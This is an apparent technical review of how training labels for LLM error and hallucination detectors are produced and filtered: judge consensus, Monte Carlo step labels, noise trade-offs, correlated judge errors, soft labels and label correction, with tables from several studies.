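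The rule also depends only on the highest-scoring token. If one token reaches 0.5, the whole answer stays, including any marks on which the judges disagree. If GPT-4.1 alone finds a second error, that error enters training with a label of 0.30. An overlap of one word can be enough to keep an answer. Under equal weights, if two judges quote neighbouring clauses and their quotes share one word, that word scores 0.50. A judge that quotes whole paragraphs will overlap with the others more often than one that quotes precisely, so it makes the judges appear to agree more.

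Min and colleagues tested the learned weights by comparing the combined labels with those of GPT-5 and o3, using token-level F1 on answers that contain errors.

| Judges combined | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.21 | 78.16 |
| QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 66.75 | 78.76 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 69.97 | 78.77 |

They attribute the gain to the smaller influence of weak judges. Part of it probably comes from the scoring threshold. A token counts as an error only if its combined score exceeds 0.5, which under equal weights and single runs means that three of the four judges must mark the same word. Real errors can easily fall short of this. Under the learned weights, a token that o4-mini marks needs little support from the other judges. Each combination may therefore consist largely of o4-mini's marks, which would also explain why the right-hand column barely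 changes as judges are added.

The weaker judges still seem to help the detector. A detector trained on the weighted labels did better than one trained on equally weighted labels or on o4-mini's labels alone. Marks from GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B cannot keep a sample in the training set, but they remain as soft labels (labels between 0 and 1) in the samples that o4-mini keeps and carry some information about errors it missed. Min and colleagues do not say whether they reran the 0.5 filter for each set of labels. If they did, the detectors were trained on different samples as well as different labels, and the comparison mixes the two effects.

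Some of o4-mini's 0.60 weight may also reflect tendencies it shares with the models chosen as ground truth, rather than accuracy, because GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini all come from OpenAI.

### The same answers labelled by two methods

Judges tend to miss the same errors, so agreement should be more informative when it is between labelling methods that fail for different reasons. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, tested this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by labelling the same 860,000 answers twice. For the Monte Carlo labels, a model completed each solution eight times from every step, and a step counted as wrong only if none of the completions reached the reference answer. For the other labels, the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged every step.

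A 7B detector was trained on each set of labels, and another on about 264,000 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K. These are their F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Part of ProcessBench | Monte Carlo labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Average | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |

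The first two columns are a fair comparison because only the labels differ. The human labels are for different solutions, so their better results may be partly due to the choice of solutions.

Monte Carlo labels did best on the easy GSM8K problems and badly on the hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the detector trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, whereas the one trained on judge labels accepted 97.1%. Both did poorly on the other part of the F1 score, locating errors, at 12.7% and 24.7% respectively. So the Monte Carlo detector raised many false alarms, while the judge-label detector failed mostly by missing errors.

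Given the labelling method, the false alarms are unsurprising. If a problem is so hard that a completion from a sound step succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, and the method labels the sound step "wrong". It can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If a model recovers from a flawed step 10% of the time, at least one of the eight completions succeeds with probability 57%, and the method labels the flawed step "right".

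Zhang and colleagues then applied consensus filtering, keeping an answer only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the error at the same step. By their own figure, about 40% of the answers were kept, though *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that the filter removed 40%. On ProcessBench, the detector trained on the filtered answers clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge labels.

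Filtering is a success compared with using Monte Carlo labels alone, and this result is usually presented that way, but the benefit over using the judge alone is much smaller. The builder has to run the judge anyway, and also generate eight completions of every step, to get a detector about as good as the judge's labels alone would have given. Training takes less time because the filtered set is less than half the size, but this saving may not require the filter. None of the three detectors compared was trained on a random 40% of the judge-labelled answers. If more judge-labelled data had stopped helping well before 860,000 answers, a random sample would have done as well.

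One of the team's finished detectors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was built with the same kind of filter and averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge that helped label its data scored 12 points lower, at 61.2, when prompted to find the errors itself. But the earlier detector trained on the filtered 860,000 answers scored only about the same as the judge-labelled one, which scored 46.5. Both that detector and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B used filtering, so filtering alone can't explain the gap between them. The later recipe, used for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, also drew on answers from more models.

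The results also depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues also had each detector pick the best of eight answers to a problem, which measures whether it prefers right answers, not whether it finds the faulty step. On this test, Monte Carlo labels were slightly ahead, averaging 65.9%, against 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. Filtering made little difference, so a builder who ran only this test would have had no reason to filter.

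The judge, from 2024, is now old, and much better ones existed even then, such as o1-mini, which scored 87.9 on ProcessBench. With a judge that good, most disagreements would come from mistakes in the Monte Carlo labels. The filter would then discard many answers the judge had labelled correctly and remove few of its mistakes, so consensus with Monte Carlo labels becomes less useful as judges improve.

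### Which answers this filter removes

Zhang and colleagues state their rule in terms of matching locations, but it also determines what happens to other kinds of answer, because Monte Carlo labelling finds an error in nearly every wrong answer. Completions that start from the last step already contain the wrong final answer, so they all end with it unless the model corrects itself. The last step therefore gets the label "wrong" if no earlier step did.

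| Final answer | Judge | Monte Carlo labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Marks nothing | Mark the last step at the latest | Removed |
| Wrong | Marks the faulty step | Mark the same step | Kept |
| Wrong | Marks the faulty step | Mark a later step, because some completions repaired the mistake | Removed |
| Wrong | Marks the faulty step | Mark an earlier, sound step, because the problem is too hard for the model | Removed |
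| Right, with sound steps | Marks nothing | Usually mark nothing | Kept |
| Right, with a flawed step | Marks the flawed step | Usually mark nothing, because completions also reach the right answer | Removed |
| Right, with a flawed step | Marks nothing | Usually mark nothing | Kept as if it were sound |

The filter therefore removes wrong answers that the judge didn't flag, without a separate rule. It also removes most right answers with a flawed step, provided the judge notices the flaw. If the judge misses it, both methods find no error in the solution, and the answer stays in the data with a false label. Among wrong answers, the filter is more likely to keep those with mistakes that a judge can see and a model cannot recover from.

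A different definition of a wrong step changes part of this table. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the success rate of completions before and after each step, and counts the step as wrong if the rate after it is less than 0.8 times the rate before it. If completions succeed 80% of the time before a step and 40% after it, the ratio is 0.5, so the step is wrong under this rule but almost certainly right under the Qwen rule. A solution with a flawed step and a right answer can therefore pass the filter, at least in principle, if the judge marks the same step.

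Zhao and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the judge and had it write and run code to check each step. They discarded a whole solution if the two methods labeled any of its steps differently. This removed about 51% of the data. Detectors trained on the remaining 23,000 examples outperformed earlier ones on ProcessBench. The result suggests a small filtered set can be enough, but it is little evidence about the filter itself, because these detectors also reason in writing and run code before they judge a step.

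They also ran more completions per step for the Monte Carlo labels, which reduces the false alarms described above. Instead of eight, they ran 32 for easy problems, 64 for most and 128 for the hardest. If each completion has a 10% chance of success, all 64 fail in about one case in 850.

### Why filtering favoured hard labels

Monte Carlo labelling can label a step in two ways. If three of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1, because at least one succeeded, and the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The soft label seems to carry more information, so one might expect it to train a better detector.

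Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3 million samples, which consensus filtering cut to 1.5 million. They trained detectors on the full and filtered sets, using hard labels and soft labels. Without filtering, the two kinds of label did about equally well, as they had in a preliminary trial on unfiltered data, where both averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. Filtering improved results with both kinds, but hard labels gained more and ended up substantially better.

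Their explanation is that noise had been hiding the difference, and that soft labels don't suit the task. Whether a step is correct does not depend on how often a model succeeds afterwards, and eight completions give only a rough estimate of that success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points.

The way the filter works supports the same conclusion. An answer passes if the judge agrees with the Monte Carlo labels about which step is the first with no successful completions. The hard and soft labels are both 0 at that step, so they differ only on the steps before it and on clean solutions. After filtering, the judge and the hard labels agree that these steps are sound, so 1 is probably the right label for them. A soft label of 0.375 on such a step is then too low, and the filter doesn't correct it. The filter therefore removes most of the hard labels'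 mistakes but leaves the main fault of the soft labels.

On the unfiltered 3 million samples, Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which counted a step as correct only if more of the eight completions succeeded. Results worsened as the requirement rose. This fits the same explanation, since a stricter requirement marks more correct steps in hard problems as wrong.

None of this is an argument against the soft labels in TokenHD. A TokenHD score of 0.30 reflects doubt about whether the text is correct, because some judges think it is wrong. A Monte Carlo score of 0.375 reflects how hard the rest of the problem is, so even a correct step can have a low score.

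### Weak and strong completers

A builder can also look for agreement within the Monte Carlo method by completing the solutions with two different models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Athena* for detectors that check reasoning about images. They had observed that a strong model often recovers from a flawed step and so labels it as correct, while a weak model often fails after a sound step and so labels it as wrong.

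In one of their examples, the problem is to find two perfect squares that differ by 133 and have the smallest possible sum. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak model continues from there to a wrong answer. The strong model rejects these factors because they do not give whole numbers, uses 19 × 7 instead and reaches the correct answer, 205. Checking the final answer therefore exposes the flawed step only when the weak model completes the solution.

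Wang and colleagues keep only the steps that both models label the same way. They checked the labels against human ones on 50 problems from PRM800K. The weak models are Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and the strong ones are Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, all from 2023 or 2024.

| Pair of models | Label accuracy of each alone | Accuracy where they agree | Steps kept (calculated) |
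|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak | 78.2% and 80.1% | 82.3% | 90% |
| Two strong | 83.4% and 84.7% | 85.6% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% and 83.4% | 94.1% | 70% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 80.1% and 83.4% | 95.2% | 70% |

The last column is not in their paper, but it follows from the others. For yes-or-no labels, if the two models have accuracies a and b, and A is the accuracy where they agree, the share of steps on which they agree is

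(a + b − 1) / (2A − 1).

This column shows why pairing similar models achieves little. The two strong models disagree on only 4% of steps, so the filter removes almost nothing, and they share most of their mistakes. If the two weak models made their mistakes independently, their agreed labels would be about 93.5% accurate, far above the measured 82.3%. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, independence would give 94.7%, close to the measured 94.1%. Agreement is therefore informative when the models fail in different ways. Adding more models to the pair brought no significant improvement.

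Fifty problems is a small sample, and the human labels in PRM800K contain errors. Still, the gap between similar and mixed pairs is about ten points, and it appears for each weak model with each strong one.

Filtering affected the trained detector much less than it affected the labels. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the weak model and Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the strong one. They trained one detector on 5,000 filtered samples and another on 5,000 random ones, then had each choose the best of eight answers. The Qwen study lacks this control, a random set of the same size as the filtered one.

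| Training data | MathVista | WeMath |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random samples | 73.1 | 45.2 |
| 5,000 filtered samples | 74.1 | 45.8 |
| 5,000 random samples, better starting model | 73.6 | 45.4 |
| 5,000 filtered samples, better starting model | 74.8 | 46.2 |

The better starting model had already learned to judge whole answers. The filter added between 0.6 and 1.2 points in each comparison. When wrong steps were also given extra weight, the filtered set reached 75.2 and 46.4, nearly the same as 300,000 samples with ordinary Monte Carlo labels (75.5 and 46.4). The filtered data took about 1/45 of the computing time to produce, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence of the filter's efficiency. But even the 5,000 random samples came within two points of the 300,000, so most of the saving comes from this test needing little data, and the filter contributes the last point or so. As in the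 Qwen study, choosing among eight answers may understate the benefit of better step labels for locating errors.

If the labels conflict on one step, their filter drops only the label for that step, whereas the filter in the Qwen study drops the whole solution if the conflict changes where the first error falls.

### Re-checking only the answers judged wrong

The rules so far treat all the labellers' verdicts alike. A builder who knows that a judge errs mainly in one direction can check only the verdicts that are likely to be wrong. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) does this for detectors that give one verdict on a short factual answer, so the location of an error doesn't matter.

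1. GPT-5 mini, a model from 2025, compares the answer with the reference answer.
2. If it finds the answer correct, the label stands.
3. If it finds the answer wrong, a second prompt leaves out the reference and asks whether the answer is correct, based on the judge's own knowledge.
4. If the second verdict is also "wrong", the label stands. If it is "correct", Fujikawa and Sato discard the answer.

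The rules never change a label from "wrong" to "correct", which is prudent because the second verdict may be the mistaken one. Discarding the answer loses one sample, but relabelling it could put a false statement among the correct answers.

The procedure discarded between 2.6% and 24.7% of answers, depending on the dataset and the policy model. It removed only answers labelled "wrong", so it discarded a larger share of those. The figures below show that share for training answers from LLaMA-3.3-70B, calculated from the counts that Fujikawa and Sato publish.

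| Dataset | Share of all answers discarded | Share of answers first judged wrong that were discarded |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3.1% | 27% |
| BioASQ | 12.8% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 16.3% | 38% |
| SQuAD | 23.9% | 41% |

SQuAD probably stands out because its questions were written to accompany a passage, and Fujikawa and Sato gave the policy models the questions without the passage. A question such as "How many people attended?" then has many possible answers, of which the reference is only one. The first verdict is unreliable for such questions, so discarding the answer makes sense. But the second prompt relies on the judge's own assessment of what is true, so it also removes false answers that the judge rates as true.

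A comparison with human labels supports re-checking only the answers labelled "wrong". Fujikawa and Sato applied the procedure to 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA, which left 1,853. Of the 952 still labelled "wrong", people had judged 83 to be correct, so nearly 9% of the error labels were still false after two rounds. Of the 901 labelled "correct", people had judged only 4 to be wrong, and re-checking this group would have taken another 901 calls to find those four mistakes. The comparison leaves out the discarded answers, so it does not show how much the second round improved the labels.

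A one-sided check also changes the proportion of errors in the data. On SQuAD with LLaMA-3.3-70B, errors made up 58% of the training answers before the re-check and 44% after it.

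## What is lost when low-agreement samples are discarded

A consensus filter can remove half of the training data. The remaining labels are cleaner, but they no longer cover the same mix of problems. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many of the discarded labels were wrong and whether the builder could have used those samples better.

### The value of a noisy sample

The calculation is simplest if every yes-or-no label has the same chance e of being wrong. Suppose that steps containing a certain phrase are wrong 10 percentage points more often than other steps. If chance flips 20% of the labels, the labels show a gap of only 6 points, because random flips shrink every such gap by the factor 1 − 2e. The sampling scatter stays about the same, so it takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples to detect the smaller gap equally well. In other words, n noisy samples are worth about

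n(1 − 2e)²

clean ones. The same factor appears in Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), in a bound on how many examples are enough to learn from randomly flipped labels. A bound is not an exact exchange rate, so the formula is only a rule of thumb.

By this rule, 100,000 samples with 20% of their labels wrong are as useful as 36,000 clean ones. A filter that keeps 40,000 of them helps only if fewer than about 2.6% of the remaining labels are wrong. A filter that keeps more samples can leave a higher share of wrong labels and still help.

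| Samples kept out of 100,000 | Noise below which filtering pays | Share of discarded labels that are wrong at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 18.4% | 35% |
| 70,000 | 14.1% | 34% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% | 32% |
| 40,000 | 2.6% | 32% |

At 20% noise, discarding samples helps only if roughly a third or more of their labels are wrong. So if judges disagree about a group of samples but three quarters of its labels are right, the builder should keep the group.

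The formula also assumes that extra data keep helping. In TokenHD, however, most of the improvement came from the first half of the data. Min and colleagues appear to have measured this only on answers to the MATH training set's 7,500 problems. They drew two answers to each, so the gains slowed after at most 7,500 answers. Beyond that point, a builder can discard much of the data with little loss, and even a small drop in noise may justify doing so.

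But Min and colleagues removed samples at random from data that had already passed the filters. Their result shows that losing typical samples does little harm, which may not hold for the samples on which judges disagree. The curve may also have flattened because all the labels share the same mistakes, which more data can't fix. Other detectors kept improving for longer as training data was added. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, the F1 score on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose from 44.6 with 16,000 training solutions to 64.6 with 128,000.

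### When the errors follow a pattern

Random flips do limited damage because they tend to cancel out, whereas judges make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 steps contain a sign error, and that the labels mark 80% of these as "correct" but are otherwise perfect. Only 4% of the labels are wrong, so the formula equates the set to about 85,000 clean samples. But more data of this kind will only make the detector more confident in marking sign errors as correct.

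Discarding low-agreement samples can make a detector worse at finding errors that few judges recognise. If only one judge in four recognises sign errors, the judges will disagree on the steps that contain them, and the filter will remove the only samples from which the detector could have learned to find such errors.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared a model's Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench with the human labels. They also had the model answer each question 16 times from scratch and recorded how often it succeeded. On questions the model seldom solved, it tended to place the first error too early. One of the stronger models also placed errors too late, mostly on questions it usually solved. So the direction of the labeling errors depends on how hard the question is for the model.

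*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of whether such patterns matter for a detector. Its dataset, TRIVIA+, consists of answers to questions about long source documents, and several people labeled each answer. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B model on clean labels and on four noisy versions of them, and tested it on clean labels each time.

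| Training labels | How the wrong labels arise | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Random flips | Chance alone | 63.1 | 73.2 |
| Dissenting worker | Some annotators' labels replace the final ones wherever they differ | 63.8 | 69.8 |
| Dissenting label | Randomly chosen minority labels replace the final ones | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| Judge model | A language model labels everything | 64.3 | 70.1 |

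In the last three versions the noise is sample-dependent, which means that wrong labels fall more often on certain kinds of sample. Random flips lowered F1 slightly more than any of these three. They did not lower accuracy, whereas the sample-dependent kinds lowered it by 2.6 to 4.3 points. Chen and colleagues list the greater harm of sample-dependent noise among their main findings, but they report no significant difference in their results section. The finding of no significant difference is safer, because the experiment covers one fine-tuned detector on one dataset and the noisy versions differ by little more than a point of F1.

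The amounts of noise may also differ. Chen and colleagues give 15% for every version, but they also report that the judge model's labels were 74.9% accurate, which would mean about 25% noise. If so, the noisiest labels reduced F1 the least, possibly because the judge itself scored 69.4 as a detector, so a detector that only imitated it would still do well.

According to the formula, 15% random noise should do about as much harm as losing half of the data. Chen and colleagues did not train on half of the clean data, so their results can't confirm this. They cite a 2022 study of text classification in which the language model BERT was robust to random flips but not to errors from automatic labelling. It is still unknown whether error detectors behave the same way.

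### Mislabelled, ambiguous and hard samples

Agreement filters seldom record why the judges disagreed. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, the data for a detector that reads a model's internal activations. GPT-4o labelled 1,876 short answers to factual questions, people reviewed the labels, and the team removed 76 samples as ambiguous.

| Reason for removal | Example | Samples |
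|---|---|---|
| Missing unit | "330", without saying metres | 23 |
| Mismatched detail | "China" against "Beijing" | 19 |
| Partly correct answer | An incomplete response | 18 |
| Annotation conflict | GPT-4o and the human reviewer disagree | 16 |

Only the last row, about a fifth of the total, consists of conflicts between annotators. Most of the other samples need a convention, such as whether a number without its unit counts as an error. Once a builder has written down the convention, the samples can stay. Under the GPT-4o prompt, incomplete responses already counted as incorrect, so the 18 partly correct answers arguably had a label.

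The team removed 4% of its samples, while consensus filters in mathematics remove around half. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because answers of a few words are easier to judge than long solutions. But whether a step in a calculation is valid usually has a definite answer, so it is unlikely that half of all solutions are ambiguous. Most of what these filters discard is probably mislabelled or hard rather than ambiguous.

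A low agreement score looks the same in each case, although the remedies differ. The examples here are invented.

| Sample | Example | What a better judge would do | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | A judge misreads 7 × 8 = 56 as a mistake | Settle it at once | Correct the label |
| Ambiguous | A proof omits a step that some readers would want | Remain unsure | Set a rule, or train on the split itself |
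| Hard | A solution divides by x, which could be 0, and one judge in four notices | Side with the minority | Ask a stronger judge or a person |

Discarding does the most damage to hard samples, since the majority is wrong about them and the detector needs them most.

Older research supports keeping some doubtful cases. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) tracked how a classifier's confidence in each training label changed between passes over the data, and called an example ambiguous if that confidence fluctuated. On ordinary tests, training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave roughly the same accuracy as training on the full set, and on data from other sources it gave better accuracy. Examples on which confidence stayed low were often mislabelled. "Ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour in training, which may have little to do with whether judges agree.

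In a 2019 study of image recognition, Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 human judgments per image and trained classifiers on the full spread of answers. These classifiers generalised better to new image sets than classifiers trained on single labels. However, people who disagree about a blurry photograph are responding to a real feature of the image, while judge models may disagree simply because some of them are weak.

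### When judges agree and are wrong

Filtering by agreement assumes that labels are usually right when judges agree on them. Whether they are depends on how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

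In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) studied how this affects unanimous panels. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the same problems without seeing each other's work.

| Benchmark | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right | All four gave the same wrong answer, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
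| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 48% (calculated) | 70.2% | 14.3% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 13% (calculated) | 76.9% | 3.0% |

In competition mathematics, unanimity among the panel's models is excellent evidence that an answer is correct. On GPQA, a filter that required unanimity would discard 87% of the questions, and 6 of the 26 remaining answers (23%) would still be wrong, though this error rate is a rough estimate because the sample is so small. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, which is low for recent models, and a stronger panel would presumably agree on wrong answers less often.

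Liu argues that wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics problem vary widely, while the right answer is always the same. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so wrong answers coincide more often. On GPQA, the models also tended to make the same mistakes, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one.

This matters for judges because a missed error leaves no room for scattering. All judges that overlook a mistake return the same verdict, "no error". Liu's models solved problems rather than judging solutions, but the formula that Liu derived for shared errors can be adapted. If each of M judges finds an error with probability a, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' failures, the chance that all of them miss it is

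∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The table applies this to four judges that each miss 30% of errors, with the correlations that Liu measured for solving problems.

| Panel | Correlation ρ | Errors that all four miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 0.8% |
| Models from different developers | 0.47 | 11.4% |
| Models from one family | 0.52 | 13.0% |
| One model run four times | 0.68 | 18.3% |

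If judging resembles solving in this respect, a panel from four developers would completely miss about 11% of errors. Doubling the panel to eight would lower that only to 6.8%.

A strict filter then makes the surviving labels worse in one respect. Under the same assumptions, out of 1,000 real errors, all four judges find 482, all four miss 114, and they disagree on the remaining 404. Removing the disputed cases leaves 596 errors, of which 19% have the label "correct". If the builder instead kept everything and counted a mark from any judge as an error, only 11% would have that label. The price would be more false alarms, since a single mistaken judge could then condemn a sound step. (A separate rule can still catch some of the 114, if the final answer is wrong.)

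### Soft labels and lower weights

Discarding a sample gives it a weight of zero, and the formula for random noise suggests that zero is rarely the best choice. In the earlier break-even case, 40,000 samples have 2.6% noise and 60,000 have 31.6%. The cleaner group alone is worth 36,000 perfect samples, and so are both groups together if every sample counts equally. Weighting each sample by 1 − 2e, where e is its group's noise rate, gives weights of about 0.95 and 0.37 and raises the total to about 44,000.

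That calculation needs the noise rate of each group. A builder could estimate it by having people check a few hundred samples at each level of agreement. Agreement alone would not be enough, because judges can agree on a wrong answer. None of the detector projects compares giving samples less weight with removing them.

Soft labels need no separate weights, because the label itself carries the judges' doubt. TokenHD, which already uses them, could in principle keep the answers that fall below its 0.5 threshold, but its loss function would cause trouble. For a token with label a, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

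qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)],

where q is the share of tokens at or below the threshold. In an answer with 4% of its tokens above the threshold, q is 0.96, and a label of 0.40 pulls the detector's score towards 0.94. Because errors are rare, q is close to 1 even if the code computes it over the whole dataset. The weighting thus turns doubt into near-certainty, and a builder who wants to keep disputed samples this way should use ordinary cross-entropy, for which the best score is the label itself.

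Purely soft Monte Carlo labels do badly because they partly measure how hard the problem is. Ding and colleagues use soft labels only for the two steps before the detected error, where the error's true location is in doubt, and hard labels for the rest. A strong model often recovers from a mistake for a step or two before it fails, so the true error tends to lie slightly before the detected one. They also divide each soft label by the model's success rate on the whole question. If completions from a step succeed 3 times in 8, and the model solves the question in half of its attempts, the label is 0.375/0.5, or 0.75.

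Both changes improved the detector, and a window of two steps worked better than either all-hard or all-soft labels. Without the changes, the detector soon overfit the wrong labels. Ding and colleagues highlight a rise in the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of an untrained model with a prompt, so much of the gain comes from training alone.

SCAN also excludes the hardest questions at an earlier stage, because it takes both correct and wrong solutions only from questions that the model solves often enough. This may be one reason why its detector accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench, compared with 87.3% for a detector trained on human labels.

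### Correcting the labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps every solution and changes doubtful labels in two stages. First, a judge reads the Monte Carlo completions and looks for ones that reached the right answer only by fixing the step in question. These no longer count as evidence that the step was sound. The second stage uses the detector itself:

1. Train a detector on the current labels.
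2. Let it score every step in the training data.
3. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, replace the label with the score.
4. Train again, and repeat with a lower threshold (0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1).

The table compares the results on ProcessBench with those of other 7B detectors from the same model family. The two middle columns are averages over the benchmark's four parts, calculated from the published scores.

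| Training data | Solutions | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo labels | 128,000 | 20.1% | 71.3% | 30.4 |
| After the first stage | 128,000 | 35.2% | 72.5% | 44.3 |
| After both stages | 128,000 | 47.4% | 74.3% | 57.4 |
| SCAN, larger version | 197,000 | 53.4% | 66.3% | 59.1 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 41.7% | 89.8% | 56.5 |
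| Consensus filtering (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 1,500,000 | 62.7% | 88.8% | 73.5 |

The first three rows are a fair comparison because the solutions are the same, and the gain of 27 points is large. It shows that a builder can rescue much of the value of noisy samples without removing any. Nearly all of the improvement is in locating errors. The share of correct solutions accepted hardly moved, although the second stage was supposed to deal with sound steps that carry the label "wrong". (Fewer false alarms early in a faulty solution would also help the detector locate the real error, so some of that benefit may appear in the other column.)

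The detector trained with consensus filtering still has the best score, but it had about twelve times as much data and a 72B judge to help with the labels. The noise-aware paper attributes the remaining gap largely to the amount of data. That is possible, since its scores were still rising at 128,000 solutions, but a strong judge also adds knowledge that small models correcting their own labels don't have. Choosing between filtering and correction would require testing both on the same solutions with the same judge, which nobody has done.

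Self-correction has a further weakness. Step 3 assumes that when the detector's prediction differs strongly from a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. The stated justification is that little noise remains after the first stage, but in the paper's own check against human labels, the corrected labels were only about 69% accurate, up from 66.5%. In the example with sign errors, a detector trained on data where one in five of them is marked would give a new one an error score of about 0.2. Step 3 would then replace the few correct "error" labels with 0.2, because they differ from the prediction by 0.8. This method can therefore fix scattered mistakes, but it overwrites correct labels where most of the labels are wrong.

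### Sending disputed samples to people

People can supply information that the judges lack, and disagreement among the judges is an easy way to choose which samples people should review. TRIVIA+ used disagreement among human annotators to decide which sentences needed more labels. Two people first labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and another two did so if there was still no clear majority. Most of the effort therefore went to the difficult sentences, and none had to be discarded.

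For the second round, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues dropped the weakest annotators and had three people label each sample whether or not they disagreed. They do not compare the quality of the two rounds, so it is unknown how much this improved the labels. After training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and pairs who agreed were 89% accurate. So if labeling stops as soon as the first two annotators agree, about one in nine of the labels they agree on will be wrong. Checking a random sample of these labels would at least show roughly how many mistakes remain.

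For a detector trained on judge labels, the most valuable samples to send to reviewers are those where a strong judge is in the minority, because these are the most likely to be hard rather than mislabelled. Reviewers will also disagree about ambiguous samples, so reviewing these is a poor use of their time until the builder has decided how to label them.

### Filtering for variety as well

A builder who discards low-agreement samples can try to limit the damage to the mix of training data. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector that checks claims against a document and explains its verdict, includes a filter for this purpose. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 label and explain 52,000 existing samples, then discarded those where its label differed from the original. They noted that this could leave too many easy cases. A second filter removed explanations that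 didn't help the model they were training to predict the right label.

The third filter is meant to preserve variety. It groups the samples by meaning and takes the most central one from each group as a probe. It then puts each candidate sample in the prompt as a worked example and measures whether this raises the model's confidence in the right label for each probe. The filter keeps a candidate if it helps on at least half of the probes. About 28,000 samples passed all three filters.

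The ablation removes one filter at a time. Scores are macro-F1, which gives both classes equal importance, averaged over 12 tasks.

| Version | Average score | Standard deviation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three filters | 86.4 | 4.6 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| No filtering | 81.2 | 6.7 |

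The detector gained 5.2 points when trained on little more than half of the data, which is good evidence that discarding samples can improve a detector. The label filter, a form of consensus filtering, made the largest difference to the average. But with only the label and explanation filters, performance was almost as uneven across tasks as with no filtering at all. Most of the diversity filter's contribution was to make performance more even, which the average doesn't show.

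The method only removes samples, so it cannot recover the hard ones that the label filter has already discarded. It may also work against rare kinds of error, because a sample that helps with only one unusual type of claim fails the requirement to help on half of the probes. A simpler safeguard would be to set a minimum number of samples for each subject and difficulty level, and to relax the agreement threshold for any group that falls below it. Si and colleagues did not compare their filter with such a quota or with a random selection of the same size.

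## Adding correct solutions to the training set

TokenHD's filters keep only answers with a marked error. A clean solution has a correct final answer and no marked errors, so its highest token score is 0. The filters require a highest score of at least 0.5, which removes clean solutions along with the disputed samples. Min and colleagues therefore add some clean solutions back after filtering. The Qwen study's consensus filter can keep clean solutions, because two labelling methods can also agree that a solution has no error.

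TokenHD's filters keep a few correct solutions, but only those in which the judges wrongly marked an error. Suppose that a policy model writes 700 correct and 300 incorrect solutions, and that the judges find the error in 70% of the incorrect ones and wrongly mark an error in 2% of the correct ones. The filters then keep 210 incorrect solutions and 14 correct ones. Adding 50 correct solutions with no marked errors leaves false labels on 22% of the correct solutions in the data. Adding all 686 correct solutions that the filters removed lowers the share to 2%.

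### What a detector learns from error-free answers

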